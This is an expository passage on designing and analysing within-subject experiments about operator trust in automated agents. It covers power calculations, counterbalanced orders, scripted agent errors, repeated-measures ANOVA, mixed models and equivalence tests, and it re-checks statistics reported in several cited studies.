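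Barber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier work had evaluated explanations during the task but not in the other phases. Experiments have tested parts of their proposal. Knocton and colleagues told participants in advance about a mine detector's false alarms, which steadied their response bias but did not help them find mines. Pharmer and colleagues explained a collision-avoidance aid in the instructions and attribute higher compliance and better performance to this, though they compared their participants with those of an earlier experiment. Neither study made the comparison Barber and colleagues proposed, between explaining something beforehand and explaining the same thing on the display.

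Operators also have to remember a briefing until they need it, possibly hours later and under pressure. A briefing can cover only what the designers know in advance, such as the fact that the agent never receives the broadcast, and not details like the machinery on the deck of a ship that nobody has seen yet.

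## How a within-subject comparison is set up

The same people can work both with and without a display, because a display is easier to remove than a briefing. Someone who has heard a briefing about an agent cannot then join the group that doesn't get one, so the experiment that Barber and colleagues proposed needs six separate groups.

### Each person as their own control

People differ widely in how much they trust machines and how well they classify ships. In Chan's experiment, average trust in the agent's analysis differed by half a point between the simplest and fullest displays, while the standard deviation among people using the same display was about twice that. With a separate group for each display, a few unusually trusting people in one group could have hidden the difference or produced a false one. In a within-subject design, each person rates both displays, so a general tendency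 to give high ratings raises both scores and cancels out when they are compared.

The benefit depends on the correlation, ρ, between people's scores in the two conditions, which is high if those who score well with one display also score well with the other. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives a formula from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney:

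N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ) / 2

The division by two accounts for the two scores that each participant provides. The term (1 − ρ) reflects how much the difference between those two scores varies across participants. In a simulation of IQ scores with a standard deviation of 15, Lakens shows that the standard deviation of the differences falls from 21 to 11 as the correlation ρ rises from zero to 0.7.

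Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80 per cent power. This means that if the true difference is that large, 80 per cent of such experiments will find it significant. With a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold, two separate groups need this many people in all:

N(between) = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 126

Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance threshold and 0.84 to the power. If ρ is 0.6, a within-subject experiment needs 126 × 0.4 / 2, or about 25 people. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how much the differences vary, and allowing for this raises the number to about 27. The table gives the result for other correlations.

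| Correlation between conditions | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 15 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that scores are normally distributed, variance is equal in both conditions, there is no carry-over, and the display has the same effect in both designs. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, moving to a within-subject design can itself make an effect smaller or larger.

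The experimenter has to guess the correlation in advance. For trust, 0.6 may be cautious, because Chan's p-value of 0.002 for the difference in trust implies a correlation of about 0.75 if it came from an ordinary paired test. The correlation also depends on the measure. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculated correlations from replications of published psychology experiments. They ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 for reaction times, but were only 0.35 and 0.55 in two sessions of a memory test. An experiment with 27 people has 80 per cent power if the correlation is 0.6, but only about 56 per cent if it is 0.3. It could therefore have ample power for response times but too little for correct rejections.

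Brysbaert also warns against counting the correlation twice. Researchers can express an effect in standard deviations of the scores or of the differences between scores, and the second form already reflects the correlation. If they enter an effect of 0.4 in that form into a power calculator with a correlation of 0.95, the calculator may give a sample size of eight when the experiment needs 52.

Adding a third display increases the number of participants needed. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations of the differences, Brysbaert recommends 50 participants if two displays are equally good and the third is better. If the middle display falls halfway between the others, the recommendation is 195, because the experiment must also detect the two smaller differences. Chan's power analysis gave 27, but it used effect sizes from Mercado and colleagues' experiment, and Brysbaert notes that published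 effects tend to be too large because significant results are more likely to be published.

### Practice, fatigue and carry-over

The drawback of testing the same people twice is that they change during the experiment. When Knocton and colleagues' participants looked for mines without help, they improved from 70 per cent correct in the first scored block to 84 per cent in a later one, even though they had already completed a training block with feedback. With the recognition system, they scored slightly below 84 per cent. An experimenter who had used only the first unaided block as the baseline would have credited the system with a gain of 11 or 12 points that probably came from practice.

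Fatigue works in the opposite direction, and an experimenter can balance both by having half the participants start with each display. This does not remove carry-over, because an operator who has read the agent's reasons still remembers them after switching to the plain display. If those reasons taught the operator to check the identification broadcast, the operator will probably keep checking it.

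In the invented example below, explanations raise accuracy by eight points and practice by four. Seeing explanations first adds six points to accuracy when participants later use the plain display.

| | Plain display | Explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display first | 76% | 88% | +12 |
| Explanations first | 86% | 84% | −2 |
| Average of both orders | 81% | 86% | +5 |

Practice adds four points to the difference in one order and subtracts four in the other, so it cancels out in the average. Carry-over appears in only one order, so half of it remains, and the experiment measures a gain of five points instead of eight. Carry-over can also exaggerate an effect, because someone who has just worked with the agent's reasons on screen may trust the plain display less than a newcomer would.

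Comparing only the first blocks gives the right answer here, 84 − 76 = 8, because nobody has yet seen the other display. But this compares different people, which gives up the main advantage of the design. With 27 participants, the comparison has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. It is a useful check on carry-over in a large experiment but is of little use in a small one.

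The choice between a within-subject comparison and separate groups also depends on the type of explanation. An explanation about one ship, such as "Deck machinery matches no merchant type", is of little use once that ship has gone. An explanation about the agent itself, such as "This agent does not receive identification broadcasts", applies to every later track, so participants can still use it after the display changes. Separate groups are safer for testing this second type, unless each display comes with an agent that has a different blind spot.

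### Choosing the orders

Two displays can be shown in only two orders. With three, the simplest scheme is a Latin square, in which each display appears once in each position (123, 231 and 312). This balances practice and fatigue, but display 2 directly follows display 1 in two of the orders, while display 1 never directly follows display 2. If display 2 leaves a strong impression, it directly affects only display 3.

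Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, describes sets of orders that correct this imbalance. In each set, every condition directly follows every other condition equally often, so researchers can estimate the effect of the preceding condition and adjust for it. An even number of conditions requires as many orders as there are conditions. An odd number requires twice as many, so three displays need six orders, the three above and their reversals (321, 132 and 213).

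Chan divided 27 participants among six Williams orders, so some orders had more people than others. The imbalance is small, and 24 or 30 participants would have avoided it. A more serious limitation is that Williams orders balance only the effect of the condition immediately before. For example, an operator who learned about the agent's blind spot in the first session will still know about it in the third.

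### Matched tracks and separate agents

Participants would recognise a track, such as a cable-repair ship, if it appeared under both displays, so each display needs its own set of tracks. If one set is easier, the display paired with it will seem more effective. Experimenters can match the sets for difficulty and rotate them so that each set appears equally often with each display.

Warmsley and colleagues did both with their image classifiers. They picked two sets of 50 pictures with the same mix of objects and the same classifier accuracy for each type of object. Their classifier was right on 99 per cent of ships but only half of aeroplanes, so a set with extra aeroplanes would have made it seem worse. When the sets were rotated in Brysbaert's simulations, the number of participants needed to detect the main effect stayed the same even if one set was much easier than the other.

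Warmsley and colleagues also gave the two classifiers different names, Wall-E and R2D2, and counterbalanced which name went with which version. If participants believe they are working with the same agent throughout, their trust in the second block will partly reflect errors they saw in the first. A new name gives them a reason to judge the second classifier separately. Neutral names would be better, because naming the classifiers after likeable film robots might raise trust in both and leave less room for a difference. Changing the name also doesn't stop participants from using what they learned about ships in the first block during the second.

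Practice trials let participants do some of their fastest learning before scoring begins. Vogl and colleagues required their aviators to score at least 60 per cent on every subtask, then gave them a short practice run in each of the four conditions. This made all the displays familiar, but it also showed everyone the automation's rationale before the first scored block. An experimenter who plans to compare first blocks should have participants practise with each display just before the block that uses it.

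### Scripting the agent's errors

Each wrong recommendation is one chance to see whether an operator catches an error. Suppose explanations raise the rate of correct rejections from 75 to 85 per cent on average, and the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how many participants an experiment would need for 80 per cent power if the agent were right 70 per cent of the time.

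| Wrong recommendations per display | Tracks per display | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 52 |
| 12 | 40 | 31 |
| 24 | 80 | 21 |

Increasing the number of errors from six to twelve reduces the required sample by 21 participants, while doubling it again reduces the sample by only ten more. At Chan's pace of 22 tracks in about 20 minutes, 80 tracks would take more than an hour per display, and tired participants might stop reading the explanations. About a dozen errors per display is a reasonable compromise. The experimenter could fit more errors into fewer tracks by making the agent less reliable, but this would also change how much participants should trust it.

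Extra trials help most when a person's responses vary a lot from one trial to the next. Simulations by the University of Geneva (2026) show that averaging over trials adds little statistical power when those responses are highly correlated. A single decision to accept or reject a recommendation is a noisy measure, so it is worth repeating. Trust ratings tend to be steadier, so asking the same questions every few minutes adds less.

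The total number of errors can also hide a shortage of one kind. At Knocton and colleagues' high false-alarm setting, only five of the 17 scripted errors were missed mines. An experimenter who wants to know whether explanations help people catch missed threats should count those errors separately.

Chan's scripted errors all had the same cause, so a participant who worked out the cause could catch every later error. If this happens in the first block, the second block no longer measures the same skill. An experimenter could vary the causes and include some tracks on which the broadcast looks odd but the agent is right, so that participants can't treat any oddity as a sign of error.

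Chan placed the errors in a pseudo-random order (random within set limits). Sensible limits would spread the errors through the block and keep them out of the first few tracks, so that operators have seen some successes to weigh against a failure. The pattern should be similar but not identical for the two displays, in case operators learn it.

Experimenters must also decide whether to tell participants when the agent was wrong. Warmsley and colleagues updated the team's score after every picture, so people could base their trust on the classifier's record. Chan, like Knocton and colleagues, gave feedback only during training. Feedback on every track lets people learn the agent's reliability without an explanation, and they bring more knowledge of the agent into the next block. Without feedback, they may never discover that their trust is misplaced, but naval operators often work without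 it too. One solution is to give feedback only in practice and have the agent make errors there at the same rate as in the scored blocks.

### Adding task load

To test whether explanations help busy operators, an experimenter can combine two displays with two levels of task load, so each person works in four conditions. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations of the differences, Brysbaert recommends 18 participants to detect an overall difference between the displays. This is fewer than the 34 needed for a two-condition experiment because each person contributes twice as many scores. If the experimenter instead divides the same tracks among four conditions, each score becomes noisier and the design no longer reduces the number of participants needed.

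Detecting an interaction takes many more people. When explanations help at only one of two levels of load, Brysbaert recommends 75 participants to detect both the interaction and the pattern behind it. By that standard, Vogl and colleagues' 24 aviators were enough to detect an overall effect of transparency but too few to detect an interaction of this size.

Four conditions need only four Williams orders, but in two of those orders participants would switch displays after every block. They would return to the plain display with the agent's reasons fresh in their minds. It is better for participants to complete both levels of load with one display before changing to the other, even though not every condition will then directly follow every other.

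### A protocol for two displays and two loads

The following protocol uses the ship task with two scripted agents, Alder and Birch. Alder never receives identification broadcasts, and Birch never receives data from the ship's own radar. Knowing one agent's blind spot therefore does not reveal the other's.

1. **Displays.** Show the recommendation and the same facts about the ship on both displays. On the explanation display, add how the agent weighed those facts and which source it lacked.
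2. **Tracks.** Write four sets of 30 ships with the same mix of labels, and test them on a pilot group without an agent to check that they are equally difficult. Make two versions of each set. In Alder's version, the broadcast exposes the agent's errors; in Birch's, the radar does.
3. **Errors.** Make the agent wrong on nine tracks in each set, three in every ten, with none on the first two tracks. Include both false alarms and missed threats, in the same proportions in every set.
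4. **Task load.** Allow 40 seconds per track at low load and 20 at high load. Chan's participants took about 33 seconds to reject wrong advice when they had reasons to read, so the shorter limit should put them under pressure. Record missed deadlines separately from wrong answers.
5. **Participants.** Recruit 96 people and assign 24 to each order in the table below. Within each order, rotate the four track sets through the four conditions and swap which agent goes with which display. This makes 32 arrangements with three people in each. Replace anyone who drops out with someone in the same arrangement.
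6. **Training.** Teach the classification rules without an agent, give feedback, and set a minimum score for continuing. Before each half of the experiment, give ten practice tracks with the next display and agent, including three errors, again with feedback.
7. **Scored blocks.** Run the four blocks without feedback, with a break when the display changes. Participants complete the trust and workload questionnaires after each block.

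| Order | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain, low load | Plain, high load | Explanation, low load | Explanation, high load |
| 2 | Plain, high load | Plain, low load | Explanation, high load | Explanation, low load |
| 3 | Explanation, low load | Explanation, high load | Plain, low load | Plain, high load |
| 4 | Explanation, high load | Explanation, low load | Plain, high load | Plain, low load |

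The scored blocks take an hour, and training, questionnaires and the break bring the visit to about two hours. Each person sees 18 wrong recommendations per display. If explanations raise correct rejections by ten points at low load and not at all at high load, with the same variation between people as in the earlier calculation, about 78 participants would give 80 per cent power to detect the interaction. A sample of 96 therefore leaves some margin.

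The first two blocks also form a separate experiment, in which 48 people use the plain display and 48 use explanations, all at both levels of load. This comparison has no carry-over between displays and has 80 per cent power to detect a difference of just under 0.6 standard deviations. Before collecting data, the researchers should decide whether this comparison or the full within-subject one will be their main result.

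## How within-subject data are analysed

A within-subject experiment produces at least two scores from each participant, and the analysis has to keep each person's scores together. In the invented example below, five people rate their trust in the ship agent from 1 to 7, once with each display.

| Person | Plain display | Explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
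| C | 4.5 | 5.1 | +0.6 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| E | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

A paired t-test uses only the last column. It divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of people:

t = 0.4 / (0.316 / √5) = 2.83

Five differences give four degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information for estimating how much the differences vary. The p-value is 0.047.

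If an analyst treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, the average difference would still be 0.4, but its standard error would rise from 0.14 to 0.67 because it would now include the large gap between a sceptic like A and an enthusiast like E. The test would then give t = 0.60 with eight degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.57, so a consistent rise in trust would look like chance.

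Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula that connects the two analyses, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

SD of differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

Here r is 0.96, higher than most real ratings would give. Lakens shows the same effect with a correlation of 0.73, using invented ratings of two films. The ratings give a t of 2.52 if a different group of ten people rates each film, and 4.74 if the same ten people rate both.

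### Three or more displays

With three displays, researchers usually start with a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether any of the averages differ. Suppose a third display adds projections, and A to E rate their trust with it at 3.6, 5.0, 5.0, 5.7 and 6.2. The analysis adds up the squared distances of all 15 ratings from the overall mean, then divides that total into three parts.

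| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Some people give higher ratings than others | 12.25 | 4 |
| Some displays get higher ratings than others | 0.93 | 2 |
| People respond differently to the displays | 0.59 | 8 |
| Total | 13.77 | 14 |

Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. F is the mean square for displays divided by the mean square in the third row, which serves as the error. Here F is 6.36 and p is 0.022. The first row, by far the largest, plays no part. In an analysis for independent groups it would join the error, F would fall to 0.44 and p would rise to 0.66. (With only two displays, F is the square of the paired t.)

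The F test assumes sphericity, meaning that the differences in scores between two displays have the same variance for every pair of displays. In the example, the variances are 0.10 for plain against explanations, 0.09 for plain against projections and 0.26 for explanations against projections. When sphericity fails, the F test gives too many false positives. With only two displays there is only one set of differences, so sphericity always holds.

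The standard correction is to multiply both degrees of freedom by a number called epsilon, which is 1 when sphericity holds and can be as low as 0.5 with three displays. The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate of epsilon is 0.65 here. The correction lowers the degrees of freedom from 2 and 8 to 1.29 and 5.16, and raises p from 0.022 to 0.047.

Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated*, simulated experiments with 10 to 300 participants to compare the Greenhouse-Geisser correction with the less cautious Huynh-Feldt correction. Both kept false positives near 5 per cent, while the uncorrected test produced too many when epsilon was below 0.70. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, Blanca and colleagues recommend Greenhouse-Geisser when the estimated epsilon is below 0.60 and Huynh-Feldt otherwise. They also doubt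 the usual practice of running Mauchly's test for sphericity first, because it misses small violations and is unreliable when scores are not normally distributed. It is simpler to skip that test and always report a corrected result.

### Checking published results

A reader can use degrees of freedom to check how researchers analysed their data. For K displays and N people, a repeated-measures ANOVA has K − 1 degrees of freedom for the displays and (K − 1) × (N − 1) for error. Chan's experiment had three displays and 27 people, so the error degrees of freedom should be 2 × 26 = 52. The thesis reports 78, the value for 81 people in three separate groups (81 − 3).

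Either Chan used the wrong analysis or the thesis misprints the number. Partial eta squared can settle which. It is the variation due to the displays as a share of that variation plus error, and Lakens gives a formula for calculating it from F:

partial η² = (F × df for displays) / (F × df for displays + df for error)

For correct acceptance, the thesis reports F(2, 78) = 17.48 and a partial eta squared of 0.40. That effect size matches 52 error degrees of freedom (34.96 / 86.96 = 0.40) rather than the reported 78, which would give 0.31 (34.96 / 112.96). Other results show the same mismatch.

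| Chan's measure | F | Partial η² in the thesis | Calculated with 52 | Calculated with 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 17.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Correct rejection | 0.79 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 5.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Trust in the agent's analysis | 5.93 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The F values also point to a misprint. Treating the trust scores as three independent groups would give an F of about 1.55, not the reported 5.93, so Chan must have compared each participant's scores across the three conditions.

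Chan's result for the time taken to reject wrong advice needs a small correction. The thesis reports F(1.5, 78) = 4.40 and p = 0.017. The 1.5 shows that Chan adjusted for sphericity, but 0.017 is the unadjusted p-value. With the adjusted degrees of freedom, 1.5 and 39, p is about 0.028, so the delay is still significant.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* also contains a misprint. For the change in decision times between blocks, it reports F(2, 142) = 29.17 with a partial eta squared of 0.03, but the formula gives 0.29.

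A more serious problem is that Vogl and colleagues' table of averages contradicts their conclusion that showing pilots the automation's rationale increased their workload. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the system-monitoring score, differed significantly between displays after correction for multiple tests. In the table, pilots did better on both with the transparent display. Multitasking efficiency averaged about 0.80 with it and 0.63 without it, and the monitoring score averaged 67.5 and 65.2. Either the table or the conclusion has the direction wrong. Pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed, so the experiment is poor evidence that transparency makes work harder.

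Vogl and colleagues' main workload test is also difficult to interpret. They describe it as a multivariate test of seven components measured in 24 pilots, which would have 7 and 17 degrees of freedom, but they report 1 and 23, which fit a test of a single combined score.

### Modelling each decision

ANOVA requires one score per person per condition, so the analyst has to convert decisions into percentages. This loses information about individual tracks. If nearly everyone misclassifies one cable-repair ship, the percentages don't show that it caused most of the errors.

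Treating every decision as if it came from a different person also makes an experiment look more precise than it is, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Chan's participants made 162 decisions about wrong advice with each display (27 × 6). If these were independent, the difference in correct rejections between the two simpler displays would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Chan's F value implies a standard error of about 5.8 points.

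A mixed-effects model uses every decision and allows for similarity between decisions made by the same person or about the same track. Its fixed effects are the ones the experimenter wants to estimate, such as the effect of the display. Its random effects treat the people and tracks in the experiment as samples from larger populations, so the conclusions can extend to other operators and other ships.

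For an experiment with two displays and two levels of task load, the model could be:

z(P) = [b₀ + b₁D + b₂L + b₃DL + b₄B] + C × [b₅ + b₆D + b₇L + b₈DL + b₉B] + person + track

P is the probability that the operator accepts the recommendation, and z converts it as in the formulas for d' and c. The other terms are:

- D is 0 for the plain display and 1 for explanations.
- L is 0 for low task load and 1 for high.
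- DL is D multiplied by L, so it is 1 only for explanations under high load.
- B is the block's position in the session, measured from the middle.
- C is +½ when the agent is right and −½ when it is wrong.
- "Person" is how readily this operator accepts advice compared with others, and "track" is how readily people accept advice about this ship.

With this coding, the second bracket is d' for a typical person and track, and the first bracket is −c. So under low load, b₁ is how much explanations increase overall acceptance, and b₆ is how much they improve judgement. If high load reduces that improvement, b₈ is negative. For the operator in the earlier example, whose c fell from −0.02 to −0.73 while d' stayed at 1.97, b₁ would be 0.71 and b₆ would be zero.

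Detecting whether explanations help participants tell right advice from wrong requires an interaction between display and agent correctness. Many analysts would leave this out and include only display, load, the display-by-load interaction, agent correctness and block. That model assumes that explanations shift acceptance of right and wrong advice equally.

The model above also assumes that everyone responds to explanations in the same way. Analysts can relax this assumption with random slopes, which let the effect of the display vary between people. *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (2019), a study of advice from honest and dishonest human advisers, used random slopes for people and items. It used logistic regression, which is similar to the model above but works with the logarithm of the odds of acceptance. To test an effect, the researchers compared the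 full model with one without that effect.

Similar models suit repeated trust ratings. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) modelled ratings taken at five points in an experiment, with a term for each participant's usual level of trust.

If the agent is always wrong about the same few cases, a mixed model cannot separate the effect of its errors from the effect of those cases. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), 68 participants each rated their trust in recommendations on 21 cases. The model allowed for differences between participants and between cases, but whether a recommendation was correct still depended partly on the case and its position. The researchers therefore treated the link between correctness and trust as an association rather than an effect of correctness alone. An experimenter can avoid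 much of this problem by making the agent right about a given ship for some participants and wrong about it for others.

### Perfect scores and small numbers of errors

Researchers who calculate d' separately for each person correct hit and false-alarm rates of 0 and 1 in different ways. The two vehicle-choice studies, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, replaced 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials used to calculate the rate, instead of using Chan's method.

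Either correction limits how high d' can go, and the limit depends far more on the number of trials than on the method.

| | 14 right and 6 wrong recommendations | 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chan's method | 3.30 | 4.55 |
| Vehicle-choice method | 3.19 | 4.53 |

Flawless performance therefore scores much lower in the shorter experiment, so d' values near the ceiling are not comparable between studies. A mixed model does not need the adjustment because it is fitted to all participants' decisions at once.

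Neither approach can make up for a small number of wrong recommendations. If a participant accepts two of Chan's six wrong recommendations instead of one, their d' falls by 0.54, which is more than the average gain of 0.43 between Chan's two fuller displays. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had 25 wrong recommendations per display, so one decision changes a participant's rate of correct rejection by four percentage points, compared with 17 in Chan's experiment.

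### Testing for order effects

The analyst can test whether the order of displays mattered by adding each person's order as a between-person factor. In an experiment with two displays, an interaction between display and order means that the effect of display depended on which one people saw first. Practice alone can cause this, as can carry-over.

The overall difference between the two orders is a better sign of carry-over. In the earlier invented example, where carry-over was six points, people who started with the plain display averaged 82 per cent, and those who started with explanations averaged 85. Practice affects both averages equally, so the three-point gap is half the carry-over. But the two averages come from different people, so a small experiment can easily miss the gap.

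*Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested for order effects in its first experiment. Participants accepted more correct advice in their second block, whichever display they used. The difference between the plain and fuller displays was not significant in the first block (p = 0.25) but was in the second (p = 0.03). The researchers suggested that people may need practice to benefit from the extra information.

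This comparison has two problems. First, the researchers used tests for independent groups, although the same people used both the plain and fuller displays, which alternated at random within the block. The printed degrees of freedom are 72, which two separate groups of 37 would give, and 70, which two groups of 36 would give, but the experiment had only 73 people in all. Treating the data as independent is the mistake in the five-person example, and it could have hidden a real benefit in the first block. Second, a significant result in one block but not the other does not show that the blocks differ. To show that, the researchers would have to test whether the benefit grew from the first block to the second.

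Adding display order as a between-subjects factor to a three-display experiment makes violations of sphericity harder to handle. *Guidance for data analysis in split-plot designs when parametric assumptions are violated* (2026) covers designs like this, which combine separate groups with repeated measures. For groups of equal size, it recommends the Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections only if there are more than 60 participants when epsilon is about 0.5, or more than 20 when epsilon is about 0.6.

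### Testing many measures

At the usual threshold, one test in twenty will on average be significant by chance when there is no real effect. Chan ran about 20 overall tests, on acceptance and rejection rates, signal detection measures, response times, workload and trust. If the displays had affected none of these measures and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been about 64 per cent.

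Chan did not correct for this, citing the small number of planned comparisons between displays. That is reasonable for the three comparisons on each measure, since with exactly three displays a significant overall F test already limits false positives among them, but it does not account for the number of measures. The result for correct acceptance (p < 0.001) would remain significant after any usual correction. The only significant workload result came from one of six NASA-TLX scales and would not remain significant, because its p-value was 0.047 and the simplest correction, Bonferroni, would require a p-value below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008.

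The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which makes real effects harder to detect. Vogl and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold is 0.005 for the smallest p-value and 0.010 for the second smallest. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

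Researchers can also reduce the problem by naming one or two main measures before they collect data. For an experiment on explanations, the obvious choice is the change in d', followed by the rate at which people accept wrong advice.

### When a difference is not significant

A non-significant result can mean that two displays have similar effects, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Two of Chan's four hypotheses predicted no difference between displays, and Chan counted the non-significant result for overall workload as support for one of them. Vogl and colleagues advise designers that transparency alone does not build trust, based on a p-value of 0.098 from 24 pilots. Neither result rules out a difference that would matter in practice.

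Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two displays have nearly the same effect. They first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, for example ten percentage points in correct rejections, and then calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 percentage points, they can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level.

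The table applies this test to three non-significant results about wrong advice. The standard errors are estimated from published figures. The estimate for the vehicle-choice study assumes that a person's scores with the two displays are uncorrelated, which probably makes the interval too wide.

| Experiment | Change with more explanation | 90% interval | Within ±10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan: correct rejections, simplest and fullest displays | −1 | −11 to +8 | No |
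| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*: correct rejections | +1 | −3 to +5 | Yes |
| Patton and colleagues: wrong advice followed | +6 | −4 to +16 | No |

Only the vehicle-choice study, with 131 people and 25 errors per display, shows that the fuller display made little difference to how often people caught mistakes. Chan's data are compatible with a drop of 11 points or a gain of eight. Patton and colleagues' data do not rule out that giving a reason made people much more likely to follow a wrong highlight.

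A Bayes factor measures how much more likely the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. To calculate it, the analyst must specify which effects are plausible. Suppose plausible effects on correct rejections follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten points. Chan's result is then about twice as likely if the displays do not differ, which is very weak evidence of no effect. The vehicle-choice result is about four times as likely, which is moderate evidence. Both results would be stronger evidence of no effect if the analyst expected larger effects, so researchers should choose the distribution before they see the data.

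Researchers should also choose a sample size large enough for an equivalence test. With 96 people and 18 wrong recommendations per display, as in the protocol for the Alder and Birch agents, the 90 per cent interval for correct rejections would extend about three points either side of the estimate. If explanations made no difference, that experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of showing that any effect was smaller than five points.
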